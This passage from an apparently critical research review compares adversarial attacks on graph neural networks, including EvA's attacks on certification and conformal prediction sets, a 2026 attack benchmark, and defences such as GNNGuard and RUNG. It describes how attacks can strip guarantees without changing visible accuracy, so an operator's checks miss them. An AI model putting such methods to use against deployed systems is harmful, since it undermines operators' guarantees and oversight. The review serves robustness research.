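PR-BCD was also better than EvA at attacking single nodes with one edge change, although with up to ten changes it failed on 16 Cora-ML nodes and EvA on only 2. On a graph of computer products sold by Amazon, EvA's lead shrank from 4 points at a 1% budget to less than 2 at 10%. On Pubmed, when both attacks respected local limits and had a budget of 15%, a GCN was 61.0% accurate under EvA and 56.8% under LR-BCD. This contradicts Akhondzadeh and colleagues' own claim that EvA consistently beats LR-BCD under local limits.

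When EvA could raise a node's degree by at most half, the GCN on Cora-ML was 56.1% accurate, compared with 42.0% without this local limit. Some of the additional damage without the limit may come from nodes whose neighbourhoods changed so much that the old class was no longer the best answer. This probably does not explain EvA's lead, because EvA spreads its changes more evenly than PR-BCD and breaks the local limits less often.

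### Attacks on certificates and prediction sets

Since EvA needs no gradient, an attacker can use it for goals other than lowering accuracy, such as reducing the certified ratio under randomised smoothing. In this method, a node's certificate depends on its top class's share of the vote over noisy copies of the graph. To make these copies, Akhondzadeh and colleagues deleted each edge with probability 0.4 and added each missing edge with probability 0.001. At these rates, a certificate against three deletions requires a vote share of about 0.968.

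If an attack lowers a node's vote share from 0.98 to 0.95, the top class still wins easily, but the node loses its certificate. EvA searches for the edge changes that push the most nodes below the certification threshold. Drawing new noisy copies of the graph for every candidate attack would take too long, so EvA draws one set and updates only the edges that the candidate changes. The final evaluation does not use this shortcut.

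On Cora-ML, EvA attacked an adversarially trained GPRGNN. With a 5% budget, it reduced certified accuracy below the accuracy of the graph-blind baseline but left the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy unchanged, so checking the model on labelled nodes would not reveal the attack to an operator.

A certificate computed on the clean graph remains valid, so it is still true that no three deletions from that graph can change the prediction. EvA makes many more changes than the certificate covers, and it is designed to leave the operator with fewer guarantees on the altered graph, not to change a certified prediction.

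EvA can also attack conformal prediction, a method that gives each node a set of classes instead of a single answer. The set contains the correct class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The operator runs the trained model on calibration nodes, which have labels but played no part in training, and chooses a threshold so that the correct class's probability is above it for 90% of them. A new node's set contains every class whose probability is above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, a node with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 gets a set containing the first two classes.

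The guarantee holds for any model as long as the new nodes and the calibration nodes are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been used for calibration. Changing the edges of the new nodes violates this condition. An attacker may want to lower the coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct class, or to make the sets larger. A set of all seven classes in Cora-ML always contains the correct one but is useless to the operator. EvA did both on Cora-ML. Coverage fell quickly for a standard GCN and more slowly for an adversarially trained one, and the sets grew for both.

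### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues argue that new attacks often look strong because their designers test them on untuned models, with a single data split and convenient targets. They used about 355,000 of their training runs for tuning and 99,000 for attacks. They tested seven attacks against four undefended models and nine defences on six graphs. Each attacker could make one to five edge changes per target and planned them on a surrogate model.

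One of the attacks was GOttack, which Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025) had published a year earlier. All four of its designers also worked on the benchmark. GOttack finds every connected subgraph of up to five nodes and counts how often each node occupies each of 73 possible positions in these subgraphs. It then links the target only to nodes whose two most common positions are at the ends of chain-like subgraphs, three or four steps from another end. About 23% of nodes qualify. On Cora, 77% of Nettack's first changes already involved nodes in this group.

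GOttack rates its candidates with Nettack's formula, so it mainly saves time. In the original tests, it succeeded 58% of the time on average, compared with 57% for its closest rivals. In the benchmark, Nettack ranked ahead of GOttack on the three citation graphs, with or without defences.

#### The choice of targets

Many papers copy Nettack's choice of 40 targets, which accounts for margins but not degrees. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets. They added 10 nodes with the most links and 10 with the fewest, and cut the number of random targets from 20 to 10. This change lowered the attacks' success rates by an average of 9.8 percentage points. For PR-BCD against a GCN on Pubmed, with three changes, the difference was 26 points.

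The misclassification rate on high-degree nodes was only 5% to 28%, even without a defence. On Cora, the three strongest attacks made models misclassify 88% of targets with one link but 6% of those with 14. Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations that ignore degree overstate the fragility of GNNs.

That conclusion depends on the budget. Nettack's original budget grew with the target's degree, while this one was capped at five changes. The number of changes needed is roughly proportional to the degree, so well-connected nodes will look safe under any small fixed budget. The 50 targets are also no more typical than the old 40. In a network whose degrees follow a power law, most nodes have few links, and these are the easiest to attack.

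#### Tuned models

Ngo and colleagues tried up to 2,187 settings for a GCN on each split of the data and kept the one that was most accurate on clean validation nodes. Tuning changed the attacks' success rates by an average of 5 percentage points, and by as much as 19, compared with fixed settings. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but sometimes harder on Pubmed. A difference of a few points between two attacks therefore means little unless the models were tuned the same way.

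#### A near-random attack

The seventh attack was a simple baseline called L¹D-RND, which uses no model. It tosses a coin to decide whether to add or delete an edge. To add one, it randomly samples nodes and connects the target to the one with the most edges. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the edge to the one whose neighbourhood has the largest feature values.

On undefended models and citation graphs, this baseline came last. Against defended models, it was the best attack in 19 of 45 comparisons when the graph changed after training. It did best against GRAND, winning 26 of 30 comparisons. Ngo and colleagues see this as a reason to question the progress of more complex attacks. However, the changes in those attacks were chosen using an undefended surrogate model. The result shows that changes carefully chosen for the wrong model can be less effective than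 a simple baseline, and changes chosen for GRAND itself might be much more effective.

#### Heterophilic graphs

The ranking changed completely on Chameleon and Squirrel, two heterophilic graphs of Wikipedia pages. The table shows how often changing one edge after training made a GCN misclassify a target. The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) flips the edge with the largest gradient on a surrogate GCN.

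| Attack | Cora | Chameleon | Squirrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 13.2% | 21.9% | 24.9% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 23.5% | 13.3% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Projected gradient | 29.3% | 44.0% | 47.7% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 58.0% | 69.9% |

Nettack had the best average rank on homophilic graphs but was second to last on heterophilic ones, behind even the near-random baseline. Its linear surrogate is unlikely to be the reason, since SGA also uses one. The high rates in the last column are surprising, because the average page in Squirrel has more than 80 links. A GCN is not very accurate on this graph even without an attack, so many of its correct predictions may have had small margins. The tuning could also replace the GCN's usual sum over neighbours with a maximum, which would let one extreme neighbour determine the result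 however many others there are.

#### A graph that most attacks could not handle

On ogbn-arxiv, only the baseline, PR-BCD and SGA finished within the 120-hour limit. FGA and the projected gradient attack ran out of memory, and Nettack took about 21 minutes to choose a single edge. With five changes, SGA made a GCN misclassify 59% of the targets, compared with 39% for PR-BCD and 37% for the baseline. PR-BCD had beaten SGA on this graph in 2021, but with access to the model under attack, which it lacked here.

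### Reconciling the two studies

EvA was not among the benchmark's seven attacks, and the two studies gave the attacker very different tasks.

| | EvA | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Answers from the model under attack, and the correct labels | Training data and labels, but not the model |
| Targets | All test nodes together | 50 chosen nodes, one at a time |
| Budget | A share of the edges at the test nodes | One to five changes per target |
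| Test nodes | Join the graph after training | In the graph during training |

With its usual settings, EvA runs the model about 512,000 times in a single attack. Few outsiders could send that many queries, each with a different version of the graph, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in some situations. EvA also selects which nodes to attack. It uses most of its budget on nodes with few links and avoids the hardest nodes, whereas a fifth of the benchmark's targets were the nodes with the most links.

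The findings are therefore compatible. EvA shows that accuracy on the worst graph within the budget is much lower than gradient attacks had suggested, which matters when judging whether a defence works. The benchmark shows that an attacker who cannot see the model and can make only a few changes will often fail, particularly against a well-connected node. This helps in assessing the risk to a particular account, provided that the benchmark's targets and budgets match the real network.

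### Why GNNGuard came first

On citation graphs, GNNGuard was the most robust defence in the benchmark. Changing one edge after training made it misclassify 5.0% of the targets on average, compared with 18.6% for RUNG, another of the stronger defences. Yet Mujkanovic and colleagues had broken GNNGuard in 2022 using attacks that link nodes with similar features.

GNNGuard's first place in the benchmark is evidence that it works against attackers who don't know about it. The benchmark's attackers planned their changes on models that accept every edge. Such attacks tend to link dissimilar nodes, and GNNGuard removes those links. Ngo and colleagues say that attacks designed to get around a defence's central mechanism were outside the scope of their study. They ran PR-BCD directly on two defended models, with only slightly different results, but this is a weaker test than an attack built around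 the defence, like those of 2022.

On Chameleon, GNNGuard's misclassification rate was zero under every attack and budget. It had deleted all the edges, including any the attacker added, so its predictions could not change. The benchmark counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so any model that ignores the graph would score zero, however inaccurate it was. The benchmark does not include a graph-blind baseline, which would have made this obvious. On Squirrel, GNNGuard's rate was 35.7% under most attacks and did not rise when the budget increased from one change to five, which suggests that something other than the attacker's edges caused the errors.

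The same doubt applies to RUNG, the best defence on heterophilic graphs. It pulls the values of linked nodes towards each other, but the pull weakens linearly as the difference between them grows and is zero beyond a cutoff. An attacker's link to a very different node therefore has no effect. In a heterophilic graph, however, many genuine links also join very different nodes. RUNG misclassified only about 1.5% of the targets on Chameleon and Squirrel when the graph changed after training, perhaps partly because it hardly used the links. It is also slow to train, taking 71 minutes on Pubmed compared with 4 seconds for GNNGuard.

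### A separation principle for feature attacks

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, gave an exact formula for the worst change to the nodes' features. Their main claim is that the graph and the model's weights contribute to this change separately:

$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\; \frac{\tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1}}{\lVert \tilde{D}^{1/2}\mathbf{1} \rVert}\; w_1^\top$$

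Here $\gamma$ limits the sum of the squared changes, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The fraction depends only on the degrees and determines how much each node changes. The size of the change is proportional to $\sqrt{d_i}$, so a node with $d_i = 100$ changes five times as much as one with $d_i = 4$. The list $w_1$ depends only on the trained weights and determines which features change.

This is consistent with the finding that well-connected nodes are hard to attack. These nodes resist changes because they average over many neighbours, but changing their own features affects many other nodes.

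The proof applies to a GCN without its nonlinear functions and an attacker who can alter every node's features by any fraction. It also assumes that the attacker wants to shift the model's outputs as far as possible rather than cause the most errors. The formula is not optimal on real GCNs. With the same budget, it lowered accuracy on Cora-ML by 57 percentage points, while an ordinary gradient attack lowered it by 76. On Pubmed, the drops were 44 and 64 points, respectively.

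Other experiments support the principle better. When Mafi and colleagues replaced either factor with a random one, the attack did only a fifth to a quarter of the damage on graphs with continuous features. A version for single targets, which replaces the degree rule with each node's influence on the target, also beat Nettack's feature attack. With five feature changes on Cora, it succeeded against 23.0% of targets and took 5 milliseconds per target, while Nettack succeeded against 19.5% and took 352 milliseconds.

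Mafi and colleagues also report that the attack did more damage than gradient methods on three heterophilic graphs, but these tests fall outside the theorem. In an undirected graph, the largest eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency matrix is always 1, but the paper reports values of 2.2 to 2.3 for these graphs.

Mafi and colleagues also used the formula for adversarial training, which raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora under their own attack from 16.0% to 41.3% and lowered its accuracy on clean data by half a percentage point. They did not test the trained model against attacks in other directions. The theorem does not cover edge changes, because its proof holds the adjacency matrix fixed, and they leave that case open.
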